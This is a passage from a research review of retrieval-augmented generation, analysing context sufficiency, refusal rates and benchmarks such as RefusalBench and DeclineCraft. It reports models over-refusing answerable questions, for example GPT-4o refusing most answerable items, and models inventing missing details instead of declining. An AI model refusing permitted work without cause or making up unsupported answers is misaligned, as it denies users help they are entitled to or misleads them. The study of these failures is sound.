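| **Both marked passages found** | 15.9%: the marked passages answer the question | 4.8%: the marked passages leave something unresolved |
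| **At least one missing** | 15.1%: one marked passage is enough, or an unmarked one fills the gap | 64.2%: the evidence is incomplete |

Almost half of the contexts that the judge called sufficient therefore came from searches that count as failures. Von Däniken and colleagues treat the marked passages as the ground truth and every disagreement as the judge's mistake. Many probably are mistakes, since GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024 and had to reply with a single word. But both kinds of disagreement also occur without any mistake in judging.

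Marked passages can fail to answer a question because the annotation is poor. *HotpotQA* (2018) estimated that 2% of its questions were unanswerable. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* rated 4% of its contexts insufficient even though each contained a marked passage.

Passages not marked as relevant can still be sufficient because annotators rarely check the whole collection. In an example from *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, a user asks why glucose meters detect glucose but not other sugars. The search returns a document explaining that the meters use an enzyme specific to D-glucose. The dataset lists this document as irrelevant, even though it contains the same passage, word for word, as the document marked as relevant, which the search misses.

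This problem grows as search improves. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* compares four search methods on 858 conversation turns, using the model phi-4 to rate whether the top five documents support the reference answer. The table counts a context as containing the answer if phi-4 rated it "yes", as lacking the answer if "no", and as neither if "partial".

| Search method | Contexts with no marked document | Share of these that contain the answer | All contexts that lack the answer |
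|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords from the latest question | 72% | 28% | 45% |
| Keywords from the whole conversation | 35% | 45% | 18% |
| Keywords from several rewritten queries | 23% | 68% | 8% |
| The same, plus search by meaning | 18% | 72% | 5% |

A good search method often finds the answer in documents the annotators did not check. With the best method here, a tester who judged the evidence insufficient whenever no marked document was retrieved would usually be wrong, and would reward a model for refusing questions it could have answered. A second judge and a blind audit by Claude Opus 5.5 also found the decline, though their estimates of its size differed from phi-4's.

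Qwen3-4B's answers support these labels. It correctly answered 62–67% of the questions for which phi-4 found the answer in unmarked documents, compared with 23–30% of those for which phi-4 judged the context insufficient. Without any documents, it answered 1% of the first group.

The choice of label also affects the conclusions. Of 258 comparisons that a study of refusal might report, 75 changed direction or statistical significance when phi-4's labels replaced those based on marked documents. Replacing phi-4's labels with the other judge's changed the significance of only 25 comparisons and the direction of none.

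### Splitting accuracy by how often search succeeds

The sufficient-context framework connects the search to the final score. If *s* is the share of questions with sufficient context, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the model's accuracies with and without it, then

overall accuracy = *s* *p*₁ + (1 − *s*) *p*₀

On HotpotQA, the results from Joren and colleagues give 0.462 × 71.9% + 0.538 × 59.5% = 65.2% for GPT-4o and 0.462 × 66.7% + 0.538 × 38.3% = 51.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a better search raised *s* by ten points and nothing else changed, GPT-4o would gain 1.2 points and Claude 2.8. The gain from a better search depends on the gap between *p*₁ and *p*₀, which is small for a model that can often answer without sufficient evidence.

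The framework doesn't describe how *s* depends on the search method. Joren and colleagues did not study how often different search methods retrieve sufficient context, which they list as a limitation.

### A model with five probabilities

Von Däniken and colleagues do compare search methods, and they treat refusals separately from wrong answers. Their model has three yes-or-no variables for each question:

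- *R* is 1 if the search succeeds.
- *A* is 1 if the model refuses (abstains).
- *T* is 1 if the final answer is correct.

In principle, *R* = 1 means that the context contains everything needed to answer. In the experiments, it means that the top five results include every marked passage. The model follows the order in which a RAG system works:

P(*R*, *A*, *T*) = P(*R*) P(*A* | *R*) P(*T* | *A*, *R*)

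A refusal is never a correct answer, so five probabilities describe the whole system. The table gives their values for the language models Apertus 8B and Qwen3.5 9B on HotpotQA with the hybrid search.

| Symbol | Probability that... | Apertus | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* | the search finds all the marked passages | 0.207 | 0.207 |
| *a*₀ | the model refuses after a failed search | 0.039 | 0.463 |
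| *a*₁ | the model refuses after a successful search | 0.005 | 0.036 |
| *t*₀ | an answer is right after a failed search | 0.258 | 0.456 |
| *t*₁ | an answer is right after a successful search | 0.519 | 0.678 |

If marked passages were a perfect guide to sufficiency, *a*₀ would be the correct-refusal rate and *a*₁ the false-refusal rate.

A fourth variable, *G*, records "generator success", or whether the language model followed the desired policy. It is 1 if the model refuses after a failed search or answers correctly after a successful one, and 0 otherwise. The policy is context-only, so a correct answer after a failed search counts as a success for *T* but a failure for *G*.

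The Bayesian model starts with a range of possible values for each probability and narrows that range as labeled questions come in. With 10,000 labeled questions, its results match those from simple counting. The method is more useful when labels are scarce, because it can use partly labeled questions and shows how uncertain each result is.

The researchers applied it to 27 configurations, combining three search methods, three language models (the third was Gemma3 12B) and three datasets. The datasets were HotpotQA, Natural Questions (real Google queries) and FEVER (claims to verify). All searches covered the same 1.7 million Wikipedia paragraphs. For HotpotQA and Natural Questions, the prompt included an instruction to reply "I DO NOT KNOW" if the paragraphs lacked the answer. It also described the paragraphs as "containing the answer", which may have discouraged refusals.

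Models with the same accuracy often behaved very differently. On Natural Questions with meaning-based search, all three models answered about 24% of the questions correctly, but their policy adherence, P(*G* = 1), was 0.164 for Apertus, 0.414 for Gemma3 and 0.496 for Qwen3.5.

### Two systems with similar accuracy

The HotpotQA case shows where such a difference comes from. Accuracy over all questions is the sum of correct answers after successful and failed searches:

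P(*T* = 1) = *r*(1 − *a*₁)*t*₁ + (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*₀)*t*₀

- **Apertus:** 0.207 × 0.995 × 0.519 + 0.793 × 0.961 × 0.258 = 0.107 + 0.197 = 0.304
- **Qwen3.5:** 0.207 × 0.964 × 0.678 + 0.793 × 0.537 × 0.456 = 0.135 + 0.194 = 0.329

Policy adherence keeps the first term but replaces the second with refusals after a failed search:

P(*G* = 1) = *r*(1 − *a*₁)*t*₁ + (1 − *r*)*a*₀

- **Apertus:** 0.107 + 0.793 × 0.039 = 0.107 + 0.031 = 0.138
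- **Qwen3.5:** 0.135 + 0.793 × 0.463 = 0.135 + 0.367 = 0.502 (0.503 before rounding the inputs)

The same probabilities give the share of all questions with each outcome.

| Search | Reply | Apertus | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found both passages | Correct | 10.7% | 13.5% |
| Found both passages | Wrong | 9.9% | 6.4% |
| Found both passages | Refused | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Missed at least one | Correct | 19.7% | 19.4% |
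| Missed at least one | Wrong | 56.5% | 23.2% |
| Missed at least one | Refused | 3.1% | 36.7% |

After a failed search, Qwen3.5 refused far more often than Apertus. It gave almost as many correct answers and less than half as many wrong ones. An operator who looked only at accuracy would see a difference of 2.5 points and might choose Apertus for a minor reason, such as its fully open training data.

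### How many of the failed searches were really sufficient?

About 59% of Qwen3.5's correct answers (0.194 out of 0.329) and 65% of Apertus's came after searches that count as failures. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that most of the two systems' correct answers are unsupported.

But a failed search usually still found one of the two marked paragraphs. Von Däniken and colleagues also report partial successes separately, and these results imply that 92% of Qwen3.5's correct answers after a failed search came when one of the two paragraphs was present. When neither was present, the model refused 72% of the time.

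One paragraph may be enough to answer some HotpotQA questions, but estimates of how many vary widely. The dataset's creators put the share at about 6%. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019), graduate students examined questions meant to require linking two paragraphs. They judged that 8% needed only one step, another 26% could be solved using only part of the question, and a further 35% had a shortcut that depended on weak distractors. For example, a question about an actress who held a government position is easy if the passages mention only one such actress, but Wikipedia has many.

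These estimates give a rough range for the share of Qwen3.5's correct answers after failed searches that had sufficient context. The range assumes that the search found the paragraph that mattered, and that Qwen3.5 answers questions with sufficient context correctly as often as when it has both paragraphs (65%). If one paragraph is enough for 6% of questions, about 11% of these correct answers had sufficient context. If one is enough for 34%, about 65% did. Using GPT-4o mini's labels gives a share of roughly half.

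Using those labels, Qwen3.5's policy adherence would rise from 0.50 to about 0.60, and Apertus's from 0.14 to about 0.21. The gap between the models would remain, so the finding that Qwen3.5 follows the policy much better seems safe, but the absolute figures are unreliable because they change with the labels. Someone would have to read a sample of these contexts to answer the question directly.

### Is the search or the model to blame?

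An obvious rule is to attribute each error to the earliest stage that failed. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) measures retrieval failures, where no chunk comes from the right source, and packing failures, where the answer is missing from the final context. It divides both by the total number of questions, so a question whose source the search missed normally counts as a packing failure too. Measuring the loss from packing alone requires looking only at questions for which the search succeeded, as Bala does.

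Whether a refusal counts as a mistake also depends on how much of the evidence the search must find. Khoeurn and colleagues report a run in which their plain RAG baseline refused 18 answerable questions. The search had found at least one marked passage for eight of them. They conclude that about half of the false refusals happened despite supporting evidence, and suspect that the strict refusal instruction was the cause. But the search had found all the marked passages for only one of the 18 questions. If each question needed all its marked passages, the model was right to refuse the other 17 under a policy of answering only from the retrieved text.

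When a model refuses after a search with poor recall, the refusal may still be the model's error, because the search may have returned plenty of unmarked evidence. Khoeurn and colleagues traced 195 factual claims in 20 answers from their own system and found that 55% rested on unmarked passages and only 24% on marked ones. They chose answers that were more complete than the baseline's, so the unmarked share may be lower elsewhere.

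When the search misses the evidence and the model gives a wrong answer instead of refusing, either a better search or a more cautious model could have prevented the error. Apertus made this kind of error on 56.5% of all questions, so attributing each one to a single component would hide one of the two ways an operator could prevent it.

### What would perfect retrieval bring?

If the search always succeeded, *r* would be 1 and accuracy would be (1 − *a*₁)*t*₁. Accuracy would then rise from 30.4% to 51.6% for Apertus and from 32.9% to 65.4% for Qwen3.5. Qwen3.5 would still fail on over a third of the questions, partly because the scoring rejected any answer that didn't match the reference character for character.

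This estimate assumes that the other probabilities stay fixed when the search improves, which is doubtful. If questions whose evidence is easy to find are also easier to answer, *t*₁ would fall as the search started to find evidence for harder ones. Returning more passages to improve recall also gives the model more text to misread.

The published results can be used to test this assumption. Replacing the meaning-based search with the hybrid raised *r* from 0.151 to 0.207. If Qwen3.5's other probabilities had stayed fixed, its accuracy would have risen from 26.0% to 28.3%, but it rose to 32.9%. The hybrid also found one of the two paragraphs more often, which the two-category model does not account for. With partial success as a separate category, the same calculation predicts 31.6%, which is much closer.

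The estimate for perfect retrieval, *t*₁, also varies with the search method that supplies the probabilities. It is 61.0% with the meaning-based search and 68.4% with the keyword method. The language model and questions are the same in both cases, so *t*₁ depends partly on which questions each method succeeds on, or on the other passages it returns.

In another study, higher recall brought almost no gain in accuracy. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, suggested a wrong answer to search agents and then gave them 20 results per query instead of five. Recall rose by 8.6 points and accuracy by 0.5 (95% interval −5.0 to 6.0). The agents had to open a page to read it in full, and they did not open the right pages more often when they had more results.

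Giving the model the evidence is a safer way to measure the effect of perfect retrieval. In a pilot with 50 questions, *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* compares ordinary search with a context that holds every article needed plus 20 distractors. All three models were more accurate with the guaranteed evidence than with up to 100 search results. Small models may gain much less. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters, when given the right passage, gave an exact answer to only 14.6% of the questions in its "unknown" group. Refusals made up 24% of that model's failures with the right passage, and most of the other failures were text unrelated to the passage.

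### Which labels are worth buying first?

Labeling thousands of questions for whether the search succeeded and whether the answer was correct is expensive. Von Däniken and colleagues tested which labels to collect first, assuming that a program can detect refusals at no cost. They started with 100 fully labeled HotpotQA questions, added 60 to 500 more questions with various labels, and compared each estimate with the result from all 10,000 questions.

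Labels for search success were more useful for estimating policy adherence, and labels for correctness were more useful for estimating accuracy. Search-success labels help more with adherence because knowing whether the search succeeded and whether the model refused determines *G* in three of the four possible cases, leaving only answers after a successful search to check. Knowing whether the reply was correct determines *G* only when the model gave a wrong answer.

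The researchers express this as how much uncertainty about *G* a label removes on average. For Qwen3.5, a search label removes 0.345 bits, a correctness label 0.154, and both together 0.526. For Apertus, the figures are 0.284, 0.200 and 0.490. If the two labels cost the same, search labels alone are the best value, because both together cost twice as much but remove less than twice the uncertainty.

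Checking the search first can further reduce the number of labels needed. The tester then has to check correctness only for answers that follow a successful search, which are about 20% of the questions for either model. This determines *G* exactly with about 1.2 labels per question instead of two, but estimating accuracy still requires the remaining correctness labels.

Cheap labels from GPT-4o mini were a poor substitute for full labeling. Adding 5,000 of them to 200 fully labeled questions narrowed the 95% interval for Apertus's policy adherence only from 0.094 to 0.080 and did not make the estimate more accurate. GPT-4o mini labeled too many failures as successes for its labels to add much.

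These analyses use the marked passages as the correct label for *R*. Where the marks are incomplete, the most worthwhile retrieval labels to collect are human judgments of whether the context is sufficient.

### A procedure for diagnosing a system

1. **Save what the model saw.** Record the passages after any shortening, and calculate both recall and the share of questions with every marked passage present.
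2. **Check the marks against the content.** For each search method, have people judge the sufficiency of a sample of contexts. Include correct answers after "failed" searches and refusals after "successful" ones, since these are the likeliest to be mislabeled.
3. **Count the outcomes.** Sort replies into correct, wrong and refused, separately for complete, partial and missing evidence.
4. **Find the largest problem.** Many refusals with insufficient context point to the search. Many wrong answers or refusals with sufficient context point to the model or its prompt. Many wrong answers with insufficient context mean that improving either could help.
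5. **Test the fix before building it.** Take questions on which the search failed, put the evidence directly into the context, and run the model again. The errors that remain are ones that a better search would not remove.

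## How well do models refuse when the passages are fixed?

If every model receives the same questions and passages, differences in refusal rates can come only from the models and their prompts. RefusalBench tests models this way, using answerable questions edited by other models. Muhamed and colleagues presented it at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026, but ran the models in June and July 2025.

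### How RefusalBench edits a text

The benchmark starts from two sets of 100 answerable questions. The first set comes from Natural Questions. Each question has one Wikipedia passage, and all the leading models under test had answered it correctly before any editing. The second set comes from GaRAGe, a dataset of questions with web documents. Each question has ten passages, up to five of them relevant.

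Muhamed and colleagues wrote 176 editing instructions with the help of language models, about ten for each combination of six defects and three intensities. A model should answer at low intensity, where the answer can still be derived, and refuse at medium and high intensity.

| Defect | Low intensity: answer | Medium intensity: refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The question asks for a car's top speed, and the edit deletes the car's color | The question asks what a purchase cost, and the text says "an undisclosed sum" |
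| Contradiction | Official records name Paris as France's capital, and a blog says Lyon | Two credible sources date a treaty to 1918 and 1919 |
| False premise | The question calls InnoTech a Google subsidiary but asks only who its CEO is, which the text gives | The question asks why John stopped attending meetings, and the text says he never attended |
| Ambiguity | The question asks for the "rate" on student loans, and the text gives an interest rate | The question asks the color of "the seal", and the text mentions an animal and a wax seal |
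| Mismatched detail | The question asks for total revenue, and the text states the total | The question asks for a national speed limit, and the text gives the limits in two cities |
| Opinion or prediction | The question asks which of two objects is heavier, and the text gives both weights | The question asks for next quarter's sales, and the text gives last quarter's |

Four models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Nova-Pro) made the edits, and each then checked every edit, including its own. The benchmark includes only the edits that all four approved. One checker would not have been enough, because GPT-4o and Nova-Pro approved all of their own single-passage edits. The final sets have 1,600 single-passage items and 1,506 ten-passage items.

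One human expert then checked 180 items from each set and passed 93.1% of the first and 88.3% of the second, which has ten passages per item. The expert saw the editing instruction and the intended defect, so these rates don't show how often a person would have chosen the same label unprompted. About one in nine of the ten-passage items is flawed, which is too few to explain the low scores that follow.

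### Noticing a defect and naming it

The prompt instructs models to answer only from the passages or to reply with a code for the defect. A refusal counts as accurate only if it gives the right code. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest refusal accuracy on single passages, at 73.0%, but scored 36.1% on ten passages, where DeepSeek-R1 had the highest at 47.4%.

These scores measure both whether a model refuses when it should and whether it gives the right code. Models were often much better at refusing than at giving the right code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 88.2% of the unanswerable single-passage items, counting refusals with the wrong code. GPT-4o refused more of them but gave the right code in only 54.1% of its refusals.

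Missing information, the defect most similar to a failed search, was the easiest for models to identify. They got 76–98% of these single-passage items right, partly because they used the missing-information code as a default, giving it in a quarter of all replies. Mismatched detail was the hardest defect to identify, with a best score of 31.1%.

Some of the mismatched-detail labels are debatable. One example pairs a question about how many arithmetic units each processor core has with a text stating only that the laptop uses "the powerful Z9 chipset". Another pairs a question about the amino acid sequence of a lion protein with a text stating that the lion is a large mammal. The prompt ranks mismatched detail above missing information when both codes fit. But a model that replies "missing information" in these cases has interpreted the evidence correctly, and a user would lose nothing by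 its choice of code.

Errors in naming the defect do not fully explain the lower scores on ten passages. Claude Sonnet 4 answered about 11% of the unanswerable single-passage items, but the published figures imply that it answered at least 47% of the ten-passage ones. It is hard to say how much of this increase comes from the number of passages, because the two sets also differ in their questions, prompts and mixtures of defects.

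### Are the answerable items fair?

The false-refusal rates are more doubtful because every answerable item in RefusalBench has a low-intensity edit, which introduces a small defect that the model is supposed to overlook. A model that refuses too many of these items may still behave normally when the passages are clean. The leading models had answered all the original single-passage questions correctly.

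The benchmark sometimes penalizes refusals that its prompt seems to require. One low-intensity example asks for the population of "the Big Apple, the capital of Brazil". The text gives New York's population and states that Brazil's capital is Brasília. The expected answer is 8.5 million, but the prompt instructs models to refuse if the text contradicts an assumption in the question. The ten-passage prompt also instructs them to refuse when ambiguity prevents a confident answer, "even if one interpretation seems more likely".

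GPT-4o refused 62.8% of the answerable single-passage items, although it had approved all of them as answerable when it served as a checker. The checking prompt included the expected behavior, which probably made approval easier. The mismatch suggests that agreement among models that have been shown the intended label is weak evidence that the label is obvious.

RefusalBench's false-refusal rates therefore measure how well models tolerate minor flaws. They are useful for comparing models on the same items, but they don't show how often a product would refuse ordinary answerable questions.

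### What was GPT-4o's refusal rate?

The 88.4% quoted earlier as GPT-4o's refusal rate on unanswerable single-passage items conflicts with its missed-refusal rate of 4.3%, which implies that it refused 95.7% of them. Elsewhere, Muhamed and colleagues give 88.4% as its refusal rate over all items, including answerable ones, and only this reading fits the other figures.

If *u* is the share of items that are unanswerable, then

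0.957*u* + 0.628(1 − *u*) = 0.884

which gives *u* ≈ 0.78. A separate figure supports this. Refusals of unanswerable items with the wrong code made up 34.2% of all GPT-4o's replies. With *u* at 0.78, that is 46% of its refusals of unanswerable items, which leaves the published 54% with the right code. GPT-4o's refusal accuracy was therefore about 52%, not the 48% that the 88.4% figure would imply.

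The result is still odd, because an even spread over the 18 combinations of defect and intensity would make only 67% of the items unanswerable. The next table shows that the high share of unanswerable items also makes refusal F1 a poor measure. Its F1 scores are calculated from the published rates with *u* = 0.78.

| Model | Correct-refusal rate | False-refusal rate | Difference | Refusal F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
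| GPT-4o | 95.7% | 62.8% | 33 points | 0.90 |
| Claude models | About 89% | 32–42% | 47–57 points | 0.89–0.90 |
| o4-mini | 78.5% | 17.8% | 61 points | 0.86 |
| A program that always refuses | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 0.88 |

o4-mini has a lower F1 than a program that refuses everything, but it separates answerable from unanswerable items better than any other model in the table when measured by the difference between the two rates.

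GPT-4o was even more cautious with ten passages. It attempted only 49 of roughly 450 answerable items, a false-refusal rate of about 89%, while Nova-Premier attempted 357. The estimate of 450 is based on Nova-Premier's missed refusals, which were 37.6% of all its replies and 53.7% of its replies to unanswerable items, so about 70% of the set is unanswerable.

On single passages, models with fewer false refusals tended to have more missed refusals (correlation of −0.78 across models). Muhamed and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off. If the figure covers the nine leading models, its 95% interval runs from about −0.95 to −0.24, so the strength of the relationship is uncertain. The correlation also does not show that reducing one kind of error within a single model must increase the other as much, because differences in general caution between models would produce the same pattern.

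Asking the models for their confidence would not have helped an operator much, because 73% to 99% of replies, depending on the model, came with the highest of five confidence levels. A threshold cannot separate replies with the same score.

### Twelve open models with one instruction

Chen, Hua and Xiao gave the 12 open models they tested a simpler instruction, without codes. The table shows the results for each model, and its last column is the correct-refusal rate minus the false-refusal rate.

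| Model | Insufficient cases answered | Sufficient cases refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 40.0% | 18.3% | 41.7 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.7% | 11.7% | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 27.0% | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.3% | 16.0% | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.3% | 11.3% | 27.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 68.0% | 7.7% | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.3% | 13.3% | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53.7% | 29.7% | 16.6 |
| Falcon3-7B | 68.0% | 16.3% | 15.7 |
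| Zephyr-7B | 82.7% | 3.0% | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81.7% | 12.7% | 5.6 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 99.3% | 0.3% | 0.4 |

Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B answered almost the same share of insufficient cases, but Qwen3-14B refused many more sufficient ones. Mistral-7B and Falcon3-7B differ in the same way. Qwen3-0.6B missed fewer refusals than Qwen3-8B, which makes it look more cautious, but it was much worse at telling sufficient cases from insufficient ones. With 300 cases in each group, the two leading models are too close to rank.

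The models answered from passages cut to 1,600 characters. If a cut removed the evidence from a case labeled sufficient, a refusal was correct but still counted as false, so some of the false-refusal rates may be too high. None of the 12 models has more than 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones.

### How much do related passages matter?

The most direct evidence comes from *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026), which used 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each question had an answerable version, with the supporting passage and nine others in the context, and an unanswerable version, with ten passages from other topics.

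The other passages were chosen at random or with one of four search methods. BM25 matches keywords, Contriever and Nomic match meaning, and GloVe, an older method, compares words by which other words tend to appear near them. Four open models (Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 and Ministral 3 14B) answered every version, so each figure is based on 400 replies.

| Source of the other passages | Refused, support removed | Not attempted, support present | Difference |
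|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 95.0% | 21.5% | 73.5 points |
| GloVe | 90.0% | 29.8% | 60.2 |
| Contriever | 76.8% | 27.2% | 49.6 |
| BM25 | 74.0% | 25.0% | 49.0 |
| Nomic | 73.8% | 25.0% | 48.8 |

The missed-refusal rate was 5% with random passages and about 25% with passages from a working search engine. The better search methods also made models slightly less willing to answer when the evidence was present, so the higher rate was not simply due to models answering more often overall.

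Scoring errors probably had little effect on these rates, since four judge models agreed on 99.9% of labels for whether a reply answered or refused. The sufficiency labels are less certain because they depend on section numbers, and a legal rule may also appear under another topic. BM25, Contriever and Nomic are the methods most likely to find such a passage, so some of the answers counted as missed refusals for these methods could be supported. The figures also pool four models, so they do not show whether one model made most of the errors.

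Even with only the supporting passage in the context, the models did not attempt 18.8% of the questions, and adding distractors raised this share. With GloVe distractors, the share of replies that were fully supported, correct and complete fell from 67.2% to 54.5%. The drop in attempts alone would account for about 9 of those 12.7 points. It would account for almost the whole loss with BM25 distractors and about half with Nomic distractors. Franzone and colleagues attribute most of the loss to worse answers, but their figures suggest that fewer attempts account for about half of it or more.

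### Half of the evidence

The legal test removes the supporting passage and its whole topic. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tests a case that is probably harder to notice, in which the model has only the first of two documents it needs. The benchmark covers South Korean fire-safety law, where one rule often relies on another for a definition.

One question asks which definition of floor area applies when checking whether a floor has enough window openings. The fire-safety decree sets the limit at 1/30 of the floor area but refers to a building decree for how to measure it. The model should choose the definition based on the center lines of walls if it has both documents, and "Cannot be answered with the given information" if it has only the fire-safety decree.

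Chae and colleagues built a set of 3,395 multiple-choice questions of this kind, after removing 1,076 that were answerable from the first document alone and 58 that were unanswerable even with both.

| Model | Correct without documents | Correct with both documents | Refused with the first document only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.60% | 85.24% | 72.10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.54% | 86.06% | 54.38% |
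| Exaone3.5-7.8B | 58.38% | 81.72% | 52.31% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.32% | 79.46% | 51.34% |
| HyperClovaX-14B | 65.13% | 84.47% | 42.97% |

Qwen3-32B was the most accurate model when it had all the evidence, yet it failed to refuse 45.62% of the questions when half the evidence was missing. Testing accuracy only with complete evidence would have missed this failure. GPT-4o refused far more often, but it also wrote the questions, which may have given it an advantage.

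The models could answer most of the questions correctly without any documents, whereas guessing among four or five options would get 20–25% right. Some of the missed refusals are therefore probably correct answers from memory. These count as errors here because the models were instructed to refuse if the evidence was insufficient.

Training on more legal text made both Qwen3 models more accurate with no documents or with both documents, but they refused even less often when the second document was missing. A company that adapts a model to its own field could easily miss this drop in refusals if it tested only on answerable questions.

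### Refusing in the middle of a larger task

The lowest refusal rates come from EnterpriseRAG, where a typical request has about eight requirements for content, format, tone and use of sources. On its 227 requests with missing evidence, the best of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.5, refused 42.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused about 34%, Qwen3-235B-Thinking 28%, GPT-4.1 10% and Qwen3-30B-Instruct 6.6%.

Miao and colleagues found almost identical refusal rates for four of these models with three different judges, so an unusually strict judge does not explain the results. The task itself may explain them, because a model asked for a summary with tables and citations can follow most of its instructions without the missing fact, whereas RefusalBench asks for either a short answer or a refusal code. They also do not report a false-refusal rate, so Claude's lead could come partly from being generally more cautious.

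When the request included explicit rules for handling evidence, only two of the 13 models refused significantly more or less often. But some of these rules concern citations or conflicting sources rather than missing information, so the comparison is a weak test of the effect of telling a model when to refuse. The same rules helped all 13 models notice conflicts between documents, which, unlike missing information, are visible in the text.

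Miao and colleagues constructed 215 of the 227 gaps. The other 12 occurred naturally in the company's records and are too few to show whether natural gaps are as hard as constructed ones.

### Do larger models and reasoning models refuse better?

For AbstentionBench (2025), Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, many of which did not involve retrieved passages. The results were discouraging. Correct-refusal rates ranged from nearly 100% on questions that nobody can answer to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average correct-refusal rate.

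Some measures can hide the effect of model size. In Chen, Hua and Xiao's results, the correct-refusal rate rises only from 46.3% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 51.3% for the largest, which is about 50 times bigger. Most of the larger model's improvement is in the false-refusal rate, which AbstentionBench's main score does not include.

RefusalBench's results on scale are mixed, although its abstract states that scale does not improve refusal. Refusal accuracy rose from 5.1% to 19.3% as OLMo-2 models grew from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored about three times as high as the 8-billion-parameter version. Only the Qwen 1.5 models stayed below 17% at every size. Training also mattered. At every size, OLMo-2 models trained on pairs of better and worse replies had higher refusal accuracy than versions trained only to imitate good ones.

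On reasoning, the tests disagree:

- In AbstentionBench, two models trained to reason refused 24% less often on average than the models they were built from. They often made up the missing details, sometimes after expressing doubt in their reasoning.
- In RefusalBench, letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer changed its refusal accuracy by less than one point, which is within the margin of error.
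- In EnterpriseRAG, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B refused 18.1 points more often than the standard version.

The first and third studies compare models with different training, while the second varies only how long one model reasons. The AbstentionBench models also date from when developers trained reasoning mostly on math and code problems that always had an answer, which would teach a model to give one. Later training may have corrected this, but the EnterpriseRAG result has no matching false-refusal rate, so it could also come from models refusing more often in general.

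The newest models in these tests are Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, and GLM-5, from early 2026. Most of the models are older, so the percentages are a better guide to which test conditions make refusal difficult than to how often a model released in late 2026 would fail.

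## Does further searching help models notice missing evidence?

In a test with fixed passages, a model can only answer or refuse, but many real systems also let it search again. This should help, because another search may find the missing fact, and several failed searches suggest that the fact isn't there. DeclineCraft, the *Minecraft* benchmark by Thakur and colleagues, is the most detailed test of this idea. The first search made models much better at refusing, but further searches made them worse again.

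### How DeclineCraft makes evidence go missing

Thakur and colleagues collected 2,642 pages of the *Minecraft* encyclopedia as they stood on 31 March 2025 and split them into 11,612 passages, the only text the models can search. They used another 170 pages, created after that date, only to write questions. The benchmark has 700 questions about facts in the old pages and 300 about facts in the new ones.

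A language model wrote the answerable and unanswerable questions in the same way. It turned random old passages into a short scenario, such as a player riding a horse across the plains, then wrote a question about a fact from a passage on a similar subject. The fact came from the old pages for answerable questions and from the new pages for unanswerable ones. The scenario steers the search towards the old passages it was based on. For 71.3% of the unanswerable questions, the first five results include one of these passages, which is on the right subject but lacks the fact. When the researchers removed the scenarios, the average correct-refusal rate of ten models rose from 50.9% to 57.4%.

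A second model checked every question against the old pages, and the researchers read all the unanswerable ones. The phrasing reveals little about which questions are unanswerable. A classifier given the questions without the names of game items scored 0.57, where chance is 0.5. With the names it scored 0.80, because new items have new names. A model might detect an unfamiliar name too, but that is arguably part of what the benchmark is meant to test.

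A recent model might have learned the new pages in training, in which case it should answer. To check for this leakage, Thakur and colleagues had every model answer the 300 unanswerable questions without any passages. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored highest, at 19.8%. Its training data ends in June 2024, before any of the new pages existed, so its correct answers must be guesses from older game rules. Since the other models scored no higher, the audit gives no sign of leakage, though a model that had learned a few of the new facts might still score below 20%.

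### One search compared with several

The 27 models, in 40 set-ups, answered every question under three conditions. In the first, they had no passages. In the second, they had five passages from one search. In the third, they started with the same five passages and judged whether these were enough. If a model judged that they were not, it wrote up to five follow-up questions, and the system added up to five more passages. This could happen up to twice.

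| | No search | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-refusal rate | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| False-refusal rate | 9.4% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

Further searching lowered the rate of correct refusals by ten points, about a quarter of the gain from the first search, and raised accuracy by 0.8 points. Answers replaced about six points of the lost refusals, and premise denials replaced about four.

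For example, GPT-OSS 120B was asked about the archetypes of the Sulfur Cube, a creature added after the cut-off. It refused after one search. After more searches, it had found the page on the Magma Cube, an older creature, and it treated the two as the same and listed three sizes.

Part of the first search's benefit may come from the change in prompt. Models were instructed to refuse by admitting "I do not know the answer" when they had no passages, and by replying that the context did not contain the answer when they had some. The second reply may be easier for a model to write. The comparison between one search and several avoids this problem because both used the same answer prompt.

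Whether the extra searches are worthwhile depends on the share of questions, *m*, that have no answer in the collection. Per 100 questions, the extra searches produce about 0.8(1 − *m*) more correct answers and 10*m* more missed refusals. The two are equal when *m* is about 7%. Below that, the searches add more correct answers than missed refusals, although one missed refusal may do more harm than one correct answer does good.

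### Longer lists of passages and better search tools

Repeated searching also gives the model more to read. To measure the effect of this extra text, Thakur and colleagues varied the number of passages from a single search. The next table shows their results averaged over eight models without thinking. The false-refusal rates for single searches are calculated from the published scores.

| | Correct-refusal rate | False-refusal rate | Accuracy |
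|---|---|---|---|
| One search, 1 passage | 58.5% | 13.6% | 54.7% |
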